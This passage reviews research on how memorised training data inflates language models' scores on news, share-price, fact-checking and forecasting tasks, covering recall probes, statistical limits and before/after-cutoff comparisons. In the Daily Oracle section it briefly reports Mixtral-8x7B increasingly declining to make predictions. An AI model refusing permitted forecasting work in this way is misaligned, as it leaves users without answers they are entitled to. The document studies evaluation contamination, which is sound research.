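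Lopez-Lira and colleagues did not break down the front-page results by year or by how prominent the stories were, so the evidence on recency and fame comes from numbers rather than news text.

### Filling in unpredictable words

Another kind of probe removes a word from an article and asks the model to restore it. Most words are poor tests because they can be guessed from the rest of the sentence. But if the Halvick article blamed the delayed orders on a customer in Tasmania, someone who had never read it would be unlikely to guess "Tasmania".

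Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, built a test from such words. A small, older language model called BERT first measures how surprising each word is in its context:

surprisal = −log P(word | context)

The researchers keep up to ten of the most surprising words in the text. In one version of the test, a word counts as surprising if BERT ranks more than 2,000 other words as more likely. They blank out one word at a time, tell the target model that the passage was in its training data, and require it to guess the missing word. An optional filter removes any word that two other small models can restore, since that word can apparently be guessed from general knowledge. If the target model restores enough of the remaining words, the researchers count the text as memorised.

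The news test compared the hundred New York Times articles from Exhibit J with a hundred CNN articles from 2023, published after the training cutoffs of both models tested. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall rates.

| Test of GPT-4 | Times articles flagged as memorised | CNN articles flagged as memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the article from its opening | 50 | 57 |
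| Restore surprising words | 44 | 24 |
| Restore surprising words, with the filter | 14 | 6 |

By May 2024, when GPT-4 no longer reproduced the Exhibit J articles exactly, asking for a continuation could not distinguish the two sets. The word test did, probably because a copyright filter has nothing to block in a one-word answer. However, it also flagged about a quarter of the articles that GPT-4 could not have seen. A word that BERT rates as unlikely may be easy to predict for a much larger model trained on text about who holds which office and where a war is being fought. Filtering the results removed most of these false alarms but also most of the true finds, and 14 against 6 is a weak result with samples of a hundred.

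When the word test was used on GPT-4 with passages from novels, about 82% of the texts it flagged were from the well-known books. With news, 65% of the flagged texts were Times articles. News may be harder to test because the model has also learned about the world it describes from other sources. The comparison between Times and CNN articles is also imperfect, since they differ in style and date as well as in whether GPT-4 could have memorised them. On GPT-3.5, an older model, the word test did little better than chance and continuation worked better. The method can therefore show that a model has memorised something from a large group of articles, but it cannot reliably show whether the model has memorised a particular one.

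### A recall score for each headline

These tests show that models have memorised a great deal, but not whether a model uses what it has memorised when a researcher gives it a headline and asks for a forecast. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) designed a test for this in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a training cutoff of December 2023, and 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 American companies from 2012 to 2023.

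**The recall question.** For each headline, the researchers first asked the model about the next trading day without showing it the headline. The prompt named the company and the date, asked whether the closing price had gone up or down, and told the model to answer "unknown" if it did not recall. The researchers then read off the probability that the model assigned to each of the three answers and calculated a recall score:

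R = P(up) + P(down)

A score near 1 means the model firmly predicts a direction, and a score near 0 means it makes no prediction. On 28 July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose about 318%. Given only the company's name and the date of the rise, Llama assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999.

The average score was 0.41. On 42% of the company-days the model put almost all the probability on "unknown", and on 23% the score was at least 0.95. The yearly average peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic dominated business news. For 2024, after the cutoff, every score was below 0.0001.

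A high recall score shows that the model is confident, not that it is right. The researchers therefore tested whether the direction of the recalled answer, measured as P(up) − P(down), predicted the actual return. Across all company-days the coefficient was 0.264, meaning that a one-unit increase in this measure went with a return 0.264 percentage points higher. The t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) was 3.53, and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. The coefficient was 0.306 in the half of company-days with the highest recall scores and indistinguishable from zero in the other half.

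The model remembered some outcomes, but many of its confident answers must have been wrong. Half of the returns in the sample were gains or losses of more than about 1%, so a model that remembered every outcome would have produced a coefficient several times as large.

**The forecast.** In a separate prompt, the model read the headline and judged whether it was good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. Gao and colleagues assume that this forecast, F, may contain a leak:

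F = honest expectation + γ × R × surprise

The surprise is the part of the return that could not be predicted from the headline, and γ measures how much remembered outcomes affect the forecast. If γ is zero, the forecast does not use the outcome, even if the model has memorised it.

**The regression.** If remembered outcomes do leak into the forecasts, the forecasts should work best where the recall score is high. The researchers therefore estimated:

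next-day return = company effect + date effect + φF + ηR + δ(F × R)

The company and date effects absorb each company's average return and market-wide movements. The interaction coefficient δ measures how much more accurate the forecasts become as recall rises. Without the recall terms, a one-step improvement in the forecast went with a return 0.209 points higher. With them, φ was 0.141 (t = 7.55) and δ was 0.162 (t = 3.64). The same improvement thus went with a return 0.141 points higher where the model recalled nothing and 0.303 points higher where it was certain it knew the outcome. At the average recall score, the interaction accounts for about a third of the forecasts' apparent power. Gao and colleagues claim only that γ is above zero, because their method does not measure its size.

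The researchers repeated the regression on 7,568 headlines from 2024, after the training cutoff, and the interaction was no longer significant (t = 1.06). They treat this as confirmation, but it adds little because the recall scores for 2024 were all so close to zero that the regression had almost no variation to use. The drop in the scores is better evidence that they depend on training data.

The forecasts still predicted returns in 2024, with a coefficient of 0.436 (t = 6.47), about twice the figure for the earlier years. Llama could therefore extract useful information from headlines without any memory of the outcome. The increase also shows that the value of headlines changes between periods for reasons unrelated to memory.

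Recall scores were highest in 2020, an unusually volatile year, which complicates the main result. If headlines also moved share prices more then, forecasts would have looked better on high-recall days even with no leak. The date effects do not remove this problem, because they adjust for the market's average return and not for how strongly shares respond to news. The proof behind the test also assumes that the size of the unforeseeable part of returns does not vary with the recall score, which is doubtful given the volatility in 2020.

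Gao and colleagues also applied the test to earnings calls, in which company executives discuss their results with analysts, and used the transcripts to forecast capital spending two quarters later. The interaction was again positive (0.512, t = 2.01), although the average recall score was only 0.028. But the direction of the recalled answer still predicted how much companies spent (t = 2.98) after the cutoff, when the model could not have memorised the outcome. Llama may be slightly more likely to answer "up" for the kinds of company that invest heavily. The recall question can therefore pick up general knowledge about a company as well as memory of a particular event.

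### What a failed recall test leaves open

As with wording, a model's failure to recall a fact is only weak evidence that it has not memorised it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues say that any recall test gives a lower bound on what the model has stored.

In one of their own tests, for example, they asked GPT-4o to "forecast" a past closing level instead of asking what it had been, and supplied the two previous closes. For dates before the model's cutoff, it got the direction right on 48.5% of days, no better than chance. When asked directly and given the same two closes, it had been right on 69% to 81% of days, depending on the index. A researcher who ran only the "forecast" version might have concluded that GPT-4o did not know the answers.

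The same can happen with newer models. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), a study of trading programs that run on language models, tested GPT-5.6 Luna's memory with a separate probe and found that the memory was present even when the program did not use it.

Recall questions also give a model fewer cues than the task they are meant to check. If Llama answers "unknown" when asked about Halvick's shares on 16 October 2019, it may still have learned that the company issued a profit warning and that a rival later bought it cheaply, and the headline about the warning may be enough to trigger that association. Dropping every article whose outcome a model recalls therefore does not leave a clean test set. Lopez-Lira and colleagues go further, arguing that no pattern of answers on older articles can separate skill from memory.

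## Why a score on older articles does not show skill

Suppose a researcher gives a model 2,000 company headlines from before its training cutoff and asks whether the company's shares rose or fell the day after each one. The model is right 74% of the time. It may have worked out some of the answers from the headlines and remembered others, and the researcher cannot tell from the score how many of each.

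### One score, several explanations

If the model remembers some outcomes and has to work out the rest, its score is a weighted average:

observed accuracy = m·r + (1 − m)·s

Here m is the share of items whose outcome the model remembers, r is its accuracy on those items, and s is its accuracy on the rest, which is the skill that the researcher wants to measure. A model that remembers a quarter of the outcomes, with r = 0.98 and s = 0.66, scores 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.75 × 0.66 = 0.74. Quite different models would get the same score:

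| Share remembered (m) | Accuracy on remembered items (r) | Skill on the rest (s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 74% | 74% |
| 25% | 98% | 66% | 74% |
| 50% | 82% | 66% | 74% |
| 50% | 98% | 50% | 74% |

The model in the last row does no better than a coin toss on any headline whose outcome it does not remember.

Rearranging the formula gives the amount by which memory inflates the score:

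score − s = m × (r − s)

In the second row this is 0.25 × 0.32, or eight percentage points. Memory matters most on hard tasks. Remembering a quarter of the items would add about one point for a model that could already get 95% of them right, and about 12 points for a model that could only guess.

The value of s also needs a baseline. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) gave GPT-4o short descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked it to predict whether each had passed. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. Given only the first half of each description, it completed 344 of them word for word, so it had clearly seen some of the descriptions in training. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 92.6%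 and 94.0%. GPT-4o's accuracy is therefore not evidence that it had skill or remembered the outcomes.

The formula also treats memory and skill as more distinct than they are. As *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023) points out, whatever a model understands also comes from its training data. A model has acquired a skill if it has learned from thousands of articles that shares usually fall after a profit warning, while it has memorised an outcome if it has learned that Halvick's shares fell 24% on 16 October 2019. Knowing that pump makers did badly that autumn falls between the two, because the knowledge is general but nobody had it on 15 October.

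### The forecast that nobody can observe

Lopez-Lira and colleagues turned this problem into a theorem. Let t be the date of the article and Q the task, which contains only information available at t. Training on everything up to 2025 gives the model parameters θ. The same training on text up to date t would have given it different parameters, θₜ. Write δ for the rule by which a model picks its highest-scoring answer. Then:

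forecast wanted = δ(θₜ, Q)

forecast observed = δ(θ, Q)

Checking the prompt for later information does not help, because the question is the same in both lines and the later information is in the model's parameters.

Suppose the model reads the Halvick article and answers "down". A model trained only to 15 October 2019 might also have answered "down", or it might have answered "up". The researcher's model and its answer are the same in either case, and nobody has trained the 2019 model, so the researcher cannot tell what the 2019 model would have answered.

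Econometricians call a quantity non-identified when different values of it fit the same data equally well. The answer a model would give if it had not memorised the news is non-identified in this sense, because the answer we observe is compatible with every possible value of it. The proof assumes only that, for each possible answer, some setting of the parameters would produce it, which is hard to dispute for a network with billions of parameters. Asking more questions or sampling many answers to the same question does not help.

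A right answer may come from skill or from recall. A wrong answer may be a forecasting error, but it may also come from recall of what people expected at the time. If the training corpus contains analysts' forecasts that Halvick would recover, the model could be answering "up" because it learned those forecasts. A poor score on older articles therefore does not show that the model has forgotten them.

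The theorem applies so broadly because it assumes nothing about how θₜ relates to θ. Taken literally, it would also apply to counting the people named in the Halvick article, since one can imagine a 2019 model that counts three and another that counts two. Lopez-Lira and colleagues exempt such tasks because later events have no bearing on the answer. That is a sensible judgement about the task, but it does not follow from the proof. Anyone who accepts the exemption accepts that some assumptions about the missing model are reasonable, so the dispute is over which ones.

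The definition of the wanted forecast has a weakness too. A model trained only to 2019 would have learned from less text and might read less well. Under the definition, that difference counts as look-ahead bias, along with any knowledge of the takeover. A researcher who wants to know how today's model would handle tomorrow's news needs a forecast made with today's reading ability but without knowledge of the outcomes in the test, which a 2019 model would not provide.

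### Which tasks later knowledge can change

Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would differ if the analyst knew what happened next. They sort common tasks accordingly:

| Later knowledge should not change the answer | Later knowledge may change the answer |
|---|---|
| Extracting names, dates and reported figures | Judging what is important or relevant |
| Counting words, finding sentence boundaries | Rating tone or sentiment |
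| Identifying the language or parts of speech | Listing risks, concerns or uncertainties |
| | Forecasting, or estimating what people expected |
| | Judging which documents are similar |

Their main example is a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to that year might call its tone optimistic, while one that has also learned about the 2008 financial crisis might call it negative. Even the left-hand column needs some care, because a model may give a figure from memory instead of the one in the article, such as a revised unemployment rate where the reporter gave the first estimate.

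Listing the risks that a company mentions requires a decision about what counts as a risk, so it is more than extraction. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested a similar task on Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it the opening remarks from 1,000 earnings calls held between September and November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020, using only information available at the time. It named COVID-19 in 6.8% of its answers, although the disease had not yet been named when the calls took place.

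They then repeated the test with calls from autumn 2018 and risks for 2019. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of those answers, compared with 8.0% for 2020. When the researchers added "supply chain" to the search, the figures rose to 19.7% and 26.6%. This last difference is more troubling for research because a reader would notice COVID-19 in a list of risks from 2019 but would see nothing odd in a supply-chain problem. The prompt did ask for a prediction, so asking only for the risks that executives had mentioned might reduce the leakage.

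Later knowledge can also affect how models read much older text. In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026), researchers had language models estimate from centuries-old documents how warm the weather had been. In all six independently developed model families, the estimates ran increasingly too warm as the documents became more recent. Removing dates and other markers of the period barely changed this. The researchers think a model roughly infers the era from the vocabulary, and what it has learned about that era then overrides the document. A historian who used such estimates to compare one century with another would find a trend that came partly from the model.

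Summarisation falls between the two columns, because the facts come from the article but choosing among them requires judging their importance. It is therefore safer to test whether each statement in a summary is accurate than to treat the choice of facts as evidence of what mattered at the time.

A model's stored knowledge can also cause factual errors in its summaries. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (2023) uses BBC articles from 2010 to 2022 and CNN articles from 2012 to 2022 to test summarisers on news that contradicts what they learned in training. A model might, for example, replace a newly appointed minister with the previous one. In such cases, outdated knowledge makes newer articles harder to summarise, which widens the gap in scores between older and newer articles for a different reason.

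Ordinary contamination can raise summarisation scores too. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) measured the effect on CNN articles with ROUGE-1, a score based on the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. With no test items in their training data, models scored 27.2 after fine-tuning (further training on example summaries). The score rose to 29.8 when the initial training data included the test items, and to 33.6 when the models were fine-tuned on them. The 2.6-point gain from contaminated initial training is modest, but it could easily change the order of two closely matched models.

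**Topic classification** is usually safe when the labels are broad and fixed. A football report is about sport whatever happened to the club later. It is less safe when a label refers to something people recognised only afterwards. In early January 2020, an editor might have filed a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan under "health" or "China", while a model trained on later news may choose "pandemic".

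For tasks that measure something in the text, Ludwig and colleagues offer a remedy that does not depend on knowing the model's training data. People label a small random sample of the articles, and the researcher uses the model's errors on that sample to correct its labels for the whole collection. In the simplest case:

corrected share = model's share in all articles + (people's share − model's share in the sample)

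If a model labels 30% of 10,000 articles negative, and in a sample of 500 it labels 31% negative where people label 24%, subtracting the 7-point difference gives a corrected share of 23%. Ludwig and colleagues found that without such a check, the choice of model or the wording of a prompt could change the size and even the sign of results in finance and political economy. The correction depends on the quality of the human labels, however. People who read the 2007 housing article today also know about 2008, so labels made at the time are better where they exist.

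### Too few new articles to settle the matter

Researchers often run a before-and-after comparison with only a small set of newer articles and report that the two scores are similar. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show why this proves little. Take the model that scores 0.74 on 2,000 older headlines and has a true skill of 0.66, and suppose that it scores exactly 0.66 on 100 newer ones. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance between samples, is:

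√(0.74 × 0.26 / 2,000 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 100) ≈ 0.048

The gap of 0.08 is about 1.65 standard errors. The usual two-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.96, so the researcher would report no significant difference and might conclude that memory was not a problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues use a one-sided test, on the grounds that memory can raise the score on older articles but not lower it. That test requires only 1.645, which puts the gap almost exactly at the threshold. If the true gap is 0.08, a one-sided test on samples of this size would detect it about half the time, and a two-sided test about 38% of the time.

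Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 newer articles. Increasing the older set from 2,000 to two million would raise the gap only from 1.65 to 1.69 standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting the gap would take about 310 newer articles with a two-sided test, or about 240 with a one-sided test. For a gap half as large, from 0.74 to 0.70, the same chance would take nearly 2,000 newer articles with a two-sided test.

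These numbers hold only if the articles are independent, and news articles seldom are. Suppose that the 100 newer headlines come in groups of five, each about a single event, and that the model's successes within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The sample then gives only as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33, independent headlines.

Splitting a test into clean and contaminated items has the same problem. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compares a model's score on a whole test with its score on the items judged clean, but this method gives no significant result when either the clean or the contaminated part is too small.

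Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that newer articles should be the main test if there are enough of them to be informative, and that otherwise the comparison is useless. The first point is sound, but the second goes too far, because even a small sample excludes some possibilities. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1.5 to 17.5 points, so an inflation of 25 points is unlikely. Reporting the interval instead of "no significant difference" shows readers how much memory could be inflating the score. Researchers still cannot assume that memory causes the whole gap, since newer articles may be harder to predict.

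### Where the argument goes too far

A single answer may reveal nothing about the missing forecast, but researchers mostly care about average skill, and a limit on memory puts a limit on that average. If a model remembers at most a share M of the outcomes, the worst case is that it gets all of those right, so:

s ≥ (score − M) / (1 − M)

If the score is 0.74 and M = 10%, skill on the items the model does not remember is at least 0.71. If the model is also at least as accurate on remembered items as on the others, skill cannot exceed 0.74, and a range of 0.71 to 0.74 is narrow enough for most purposes. If M = 50%, the lower limit falls to 0.48, and the score is almost useless as a measure of skill.

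M is hard to find because recall tests give only a lower bound on what a model remembers, and this calculation needs an upper bound. Ludwig and colleagues describe situations in which a researcher can argue that M is zero. In one, the model's parameters were public before the test articles appeared. In another, the test uses confidential documents, such as case notes on pretrial release, that never reached the web. The outcomes must then be confidential too, because a model that has never seen the case notes can still learn from a newspaper that a defendant was released.

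Ludwig and colleagues also argue that random sampling removes leakage. A researcher who draws abstracts at random from all economics papers published between 2000 and 2020, and has a model predict their citations, chooses independently of whatever the developer trained on. Formally, leakage depends on the ratio

P(in the training corpus | in the researcher's sample) / P(in the training corpus) − 1

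which random sampling sets to zero. But this makes the sample representative of the whole collection, memories included. If the model has memorised the citation counts of a quarter of all the papers, it will have memorised about a quarter of the sample. The score is then a fair estimate of how well the model predicts citations for those papers, and still no guide to papers whose citations lie in the future.

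#### Tests where the skill is known in advance

Memory is easier to measure when nobody could have predicted the outcome. Economists often treat very close elections as random, so a model with no knowledge of later events should pick the winner half the time. Sarkar and Vafa gave Llama-2-70B the biographies of the two leading candidates in US House races from 2014 to 2022. In races with margins of 0.5% to 2%, it chose the winner 70% to 80% of the time.

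With s fixed at 0.5, the mixture formula gives m, the share of winners the model remembered. If the model was right about 98% of the winners it remembered, that share was between about 42% and 63%. This estimate assumes that the biographies contained no hints, but a biography updated after the vote might well have contained some. As with a recall test, failure would not show that the model lacked knowledge of later events.

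#### Planting test items in the training data

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately put some test items into the training corpus, in known numbers, and use them to learn what memorisation looks like in that model. The researcher can then correct the score item by item:

corrected score = average of [p × c + (1 − p) × y]

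For each item, p is the estimated probability that it was in the training corpus, c is the probability that the model would have answered it correctly without having seen it, and y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. The formula keeps the actual result, y, when p is low and replaces it with c, estimated from how a second model handled the same item, when p is high.

The researchers tested this on pairs of models with 8 billion parameters each, which differed only in that one of each pair had trained on extra copies of test questions. The untouched model supplied the true score. They ran simulated tests of 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with 30% of the questions contaminated. The figures below are typical errors in percentage points:

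| Contaminated questions | Copies of each | No correction | Dropping likely memorised items | Item-by-item formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random | 16 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random | 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones | 64 or 256 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones | 64 or 256 | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The correction works well when contamination is random, and ten planted examples were enough to calibrate the estimate of p. It works badly when the model has memorised the hard questions, because dropping them leaves a set that is easier than the full one. News is probably similar, because reporters write most about surprising outcomes, such as Kodak's 318% rise, so the outcomes a model remembers best are often those that were hardest to foresee. Wei and colleagues planted only exact copies, whereas a news outcome appears in training data in many different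 wordings. The method also requires the developer's help, which outside researchers seldom have.

#### Checking the stated reasons

Another approach is to examine the model's explanation for its forecast. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits the explanation into separate claims and dates each one to the earliest time someone could have known it or worked it out. A claim is a leak if that date is later than the date of the forecast. For a forecast made on 15 October 2019, "Halvick has cut its forecast to £31 million" is legitimate, but "Halvick was heading for a takeover" is a leak.

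The researchers then give each claim a Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much the prediction changes when that claim is added to different combinations of the others. The larger a leaked claim's value, the more it distorted the forecast. This identifies individual bad forecasts, which an average over many forecasts cannot do. However, it only detects knowledge that the model states, and a model may answer "down" because of the takeover but mention only the delayed orders.

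#### Building the missing model

The two-worlds proof depends on nobody having trained the 2019 model, but researchers have now trained small models of this kind. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared versions of the same model trained on text up to different years, using each to forecast share prices from the same news. With the paper's own instruction-trained model, trading on the forecasts earned 28.3 hundredths of a percentage point when the model had trained on no text from later years, and 33.0 when it had. About a seventh of the higher figure was therefore look-ahead bias. The corresponding figures for PIT-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, were 29.6 and 32.7.

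Most of the performance remained in both cases, which the theorem alone could not show. The result may not hold for the large commercial models that most researchers use, because larger models generally memorise more and their developers do not release matching versions with earlier cutoffs for comparison.

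## Scores on news tasks before and after the training cutoff

News keeps appearing after any cutoff, so researchers can compare scores on older and newer articles even for a commercial model. If memory helped with the older articles, scores should be lower on the newer ones. They often are, but the drop may have several causes besides memory.

### Questions written from each day's news

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) introduced Daily Oracle, a test that generates about 17 questions a day from the news. Each day the software picks six articles from outlets such as CNN, NPR and CNBC, three at random and three on heavily covered topics. A language model summarises each article and drops it if it reports no new event, so that the publication date can serve as the date the answer became known. For each remaining article, a stronger model writes two yes-or-no questions, one whose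 answer is yes and one whose answer is no, and two multiple-choice questions with three invented wrong options each. Finally, a model scores every question on seven criteria, such as whether anyone could have known the answer earlier, and keeps those with at least 13 of 14 points. When four people checked 60 questions, their combined verdict matched the model's on 85% of them.

One question asks who will go on the injured list before the New York Mets' game on 29 May 2024. For a model whose training data run past that date, this is a test of recall as much as of forecasting. The published results cover 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024. These are the scores of five of the eight models on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%:

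| Model (end of training data) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (September 2021) | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3-8B (March 2023) | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 (April 2023) | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (April 2024) | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B (July 2024) | 47.9% | 50.7% | 46.8% | 45.2% | 43.3% |

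Averaged over all eight models, accuracy on these questions fell from 58.3% at the start of the period to 51.7% at the end. On the yes-or-no questions it fell from 64.7% to 50.7%, about the same as a coin toss. Part of this second fall is due to refusals, which Dai and colleagues counted as wrong answers. Mixtral-8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, scored only 36% on the yes-or-no questions of 2024 because it increasingly declined to predict.

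The timing of the drops in score is more informative than their size. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, the steepest yearly drop came in the year the training data ended or the year after. All the models answered the same questions, so harder questions alone cannot explain why GPT-4 lost ten points between 2022 and 2023 while Claude, whose data covered both years, lost five. For most of 2023, GPT-4 lacked both the answers and the background that any newspaper reader would have had, such as who was leading a party or which company was in trouble. Its extra five-point loss reflects both gaps.

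Claude's score also fell before its cutoff. Dai and colleagues suggest that the training corpus contains less text about the most recent months, because people keep writing about an event online for years. Nearly all the models' scores fell faster after September 2021, and the researchers suspect that many corpora contain more text from before that date.

In another version of the test, the models received the article each question came from. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but for most models it still declined over the years. A model that has the article has little need of memory, so the remaining decline probably has another cause. Dai and colleagues attribute it to the models' outdated grasp of names and language. The later questions may also be worse, since GPT-4 and its successor wrote them with increasingly outdated knowledge of the world.

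### Telling true stories from false ones

An early comparison shows how a changing mix of stories can mislead. In *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2023) had an OpenAI model with training data to June 2021 rate 22,337 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The model gave 80 or more to 58.3% of the statements from before the cutoff and 53.2% of those from after it. PolitiFact's journalists had put 72% of the later statements in their two worst categories. The researchers concluded that the model had become less able to spot falsehoods.

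Those figures are shares of ratings, however, and do not measure accuracy. PolitiFact had begun to check many more social media posts, most of them false. Its journalists judged about 95% of the statements in the site's Facebook category to be false, compared with 69% of all statements. The model rated two-thirds of all statements true. A program that called two-thirds of statements true at random would be right 48% of the time if 45% of the statements were true, and 43% of the time if only 28% were. Its accuracy would fall by more than five points without any loss of knowledge.

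*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,700 articles from 2016 to 2020 and 2,801 news items from after the models' cutoffs. It paired each with a negated version written by software, which kept the proportion of true to false stories the same in both sets. A model earned a point only if it accepted the true version and rejected the negated one. The last two columns below, calculated from the published accuracies, show how much more often each model accepted true stories than negated ones.

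| Model | Both right, before | Both right, after | Extra acceptance of true stories, before | Extra acceptance of true stories, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26% | 21% | 20 points | 17 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19% | 15% | 6 points | 7 points |
| Phi-3-mini | 12% | 8% | 11 points | 7 points |

The Llama models lost about five points on average. The samples were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, unlike in the earlier example with only 100 newer articles. But even before the cutoff, the models did no better than the 25% expected from guessing at random on each version of a story. The smaller Llama model lost points on the paired score because it became more inclined to answer "false", not because it became worse at telling true from false. The two sets of stories also differed, as the older one covered 27 American publications and the newer one contained only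 political news. The drop is therefore weak evidence of memorisation.

Alessa and colleagues also had models summarise news interviews, and found that the summaries changed the tone of the original in 22% to 26% of cases. They did not compare interviews from different dates, so these figures cannot show whether memory helped. The experiment that put CNN test items into the training data is still better evidence of how memory affects summaries.

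### Fact-checking with later evidence

Fact-checking systems usually search for evidence before they give a verdict, so the date of the claim matters as well as the model's training cutoff. In April 2020 Facebook removed posts saying that COVID-19 came out of a laboratory, and in May 2021 it allowed them again. A model that checks the claim today may have learned about the later debate in training, or its search may return a later article. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to measure these two effects separately on AVeriTeC, a collection of claims with verdicts by human fact-checkers.

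To look for remembered answers, researchers gave Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 2,554 claims without evidence, and then the same claims with names, places and dates removed. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that the model labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell less because 68% of the claims were false, and the model rejected even more of those once the names, places and dates were removed.

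Removing names also removes information that a fact-checker needs. Lu and Setiawan therefore repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, an older model whose training data end in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. Unlike Qwen, it accepted more claims without names, both true and false. They attribute most of Qwen's fall to remembered outcomes. The control does not fully support this, because GPT-2-XL was too weak to make much use of the names and scored worse than a program that always answered "false". A capable model that had never seen the outcomes might still do much worse when "Russia has developed a new vaccine" becomes "[place] has developed a new vaccine".

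The researchers recovered publication dates for the evidence from the web pages that come with the claims. Of the 2,232 pieces of evidence with a reliable date, 19% appeared after the claim. Qwen judged 84.4% of 2,513 claims correctly with all the evidence, and 78.2% with only the evidence shown to predate the claim. Much of this 6.3-point gap comes from lost evidence rather than hindsight, because the date filter left no evidence at all for 54% of the claims. Where some earlier evidence remained, the gap was 3.1 points. That is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since the filter also dropped old pages that had no date.

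The gap vanished on QuanTemp++, a set of numerical claims in which only 4% of the evidence is later than the claim. The size of the retrieval leakage thus depends on how a test's makers gathered its documents. Lu and Setiawan did not test claims from after Qwen's training cutoff. A before-and-after comparison that supplies documents would need the same date filter on both sides of the cutoff, because later articles could otherwise supply the answers and hide a drop in memory.

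### Forecasting share prices from headlines

A model's total score may also stay level while one part of it falls sharply. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) found this in forecasts from Dow Jones headlines between 2004 and 2025. The study turned each headline into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text internally, and used a regression fitted to earlier years to forecast the next day's share returns from the embeddings. It compared Llama-2, with 13 billion parameters and training data to September 2022; RoBERTa, a smaller model with data to July 2019; and ChronoGPT, a point-in-time model with data only to December 1999.

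He scored the forecasts by how well their ranking of companies matched the ranking of actual returns, where 0% means no relation and 100% a perfect match. Daily share returns are so erratic that even a score of 2% is valuable to a trader. Llama-2 scored 2.67% over the whole period and 2.30% in 2023 to 2025, after its cutoff. The scores of RoBERTa and ChronoGPT fell by a similar proportion, so the totals give no evidence of memorisation. Gao and colleagues' forecasts had done no worse after their model's cutoff.

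He then split each forecast into a steady part, which is the average forecast from the company's news over the previous year, and a new part, which is what the latest headline adds.

| Part of the forecast | Model | 2004–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Llama-2 | 1.34% | 0.61% |
| Steady | RoBERTa | 0.68% | 0.85% |
| New | Llama-2 | 2.09% | 2.10% |
| New | RoBERTa | 2.29% | 1.87% |

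The score of Llama-2's steady part fell by more than half, while RoBERTa's improved. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because a memorised link between Halvick Pumps and collapse could affect the embedding of every Halvick headline, whatever it reported. The link would help forecast only returns from before the cutoff.

Llama-2's steady part kept about 36% of its earlier accuracy after the cutoff, relative to RoBERTa's, with a 90% interval from 21% to 68%. He repeated the calculation with false cutoffs in January of each year from 2008 to 2016, and none gave a fall as large. The loss was also greater for companies with heavy press coverage than for those with little, which fits the recall tests, although the intervals overlap.

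In He's mathematical model of the process, memory accounts for 62% of the steady part's predictive power before 2023. That figure depends on the assumption that, without memory, the scores of Llama-2 and RoBERTa would have changed by the same proportion. He's model also fails to account for the fading of Llama-2's advantage from 2021, more than a year before its stated cutoff. Llama-2's effective cutoff may be earlier than the stated one.

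### Contaminated questions with no fall

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed in *Test of Time* that whether scores fall after the cutoff depends on how the questions are written, so the absence of a fall may not mean that the test items are clean. They had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, write 1,643 multi-step problems from mathematics and physics papers that appeared online between May 2023 and June 2025. Eight models with cutoffs in that period scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on problems from after their cutoffs.

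The researchers then blanked out key terms in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to restore them. This time, scores fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after the cutoff. The scores of three other models, tested on blanks from an earlier collection of papers, fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. All the tests used the same kind of paper, but only the fill-in-the-blank tests kept the original wording.

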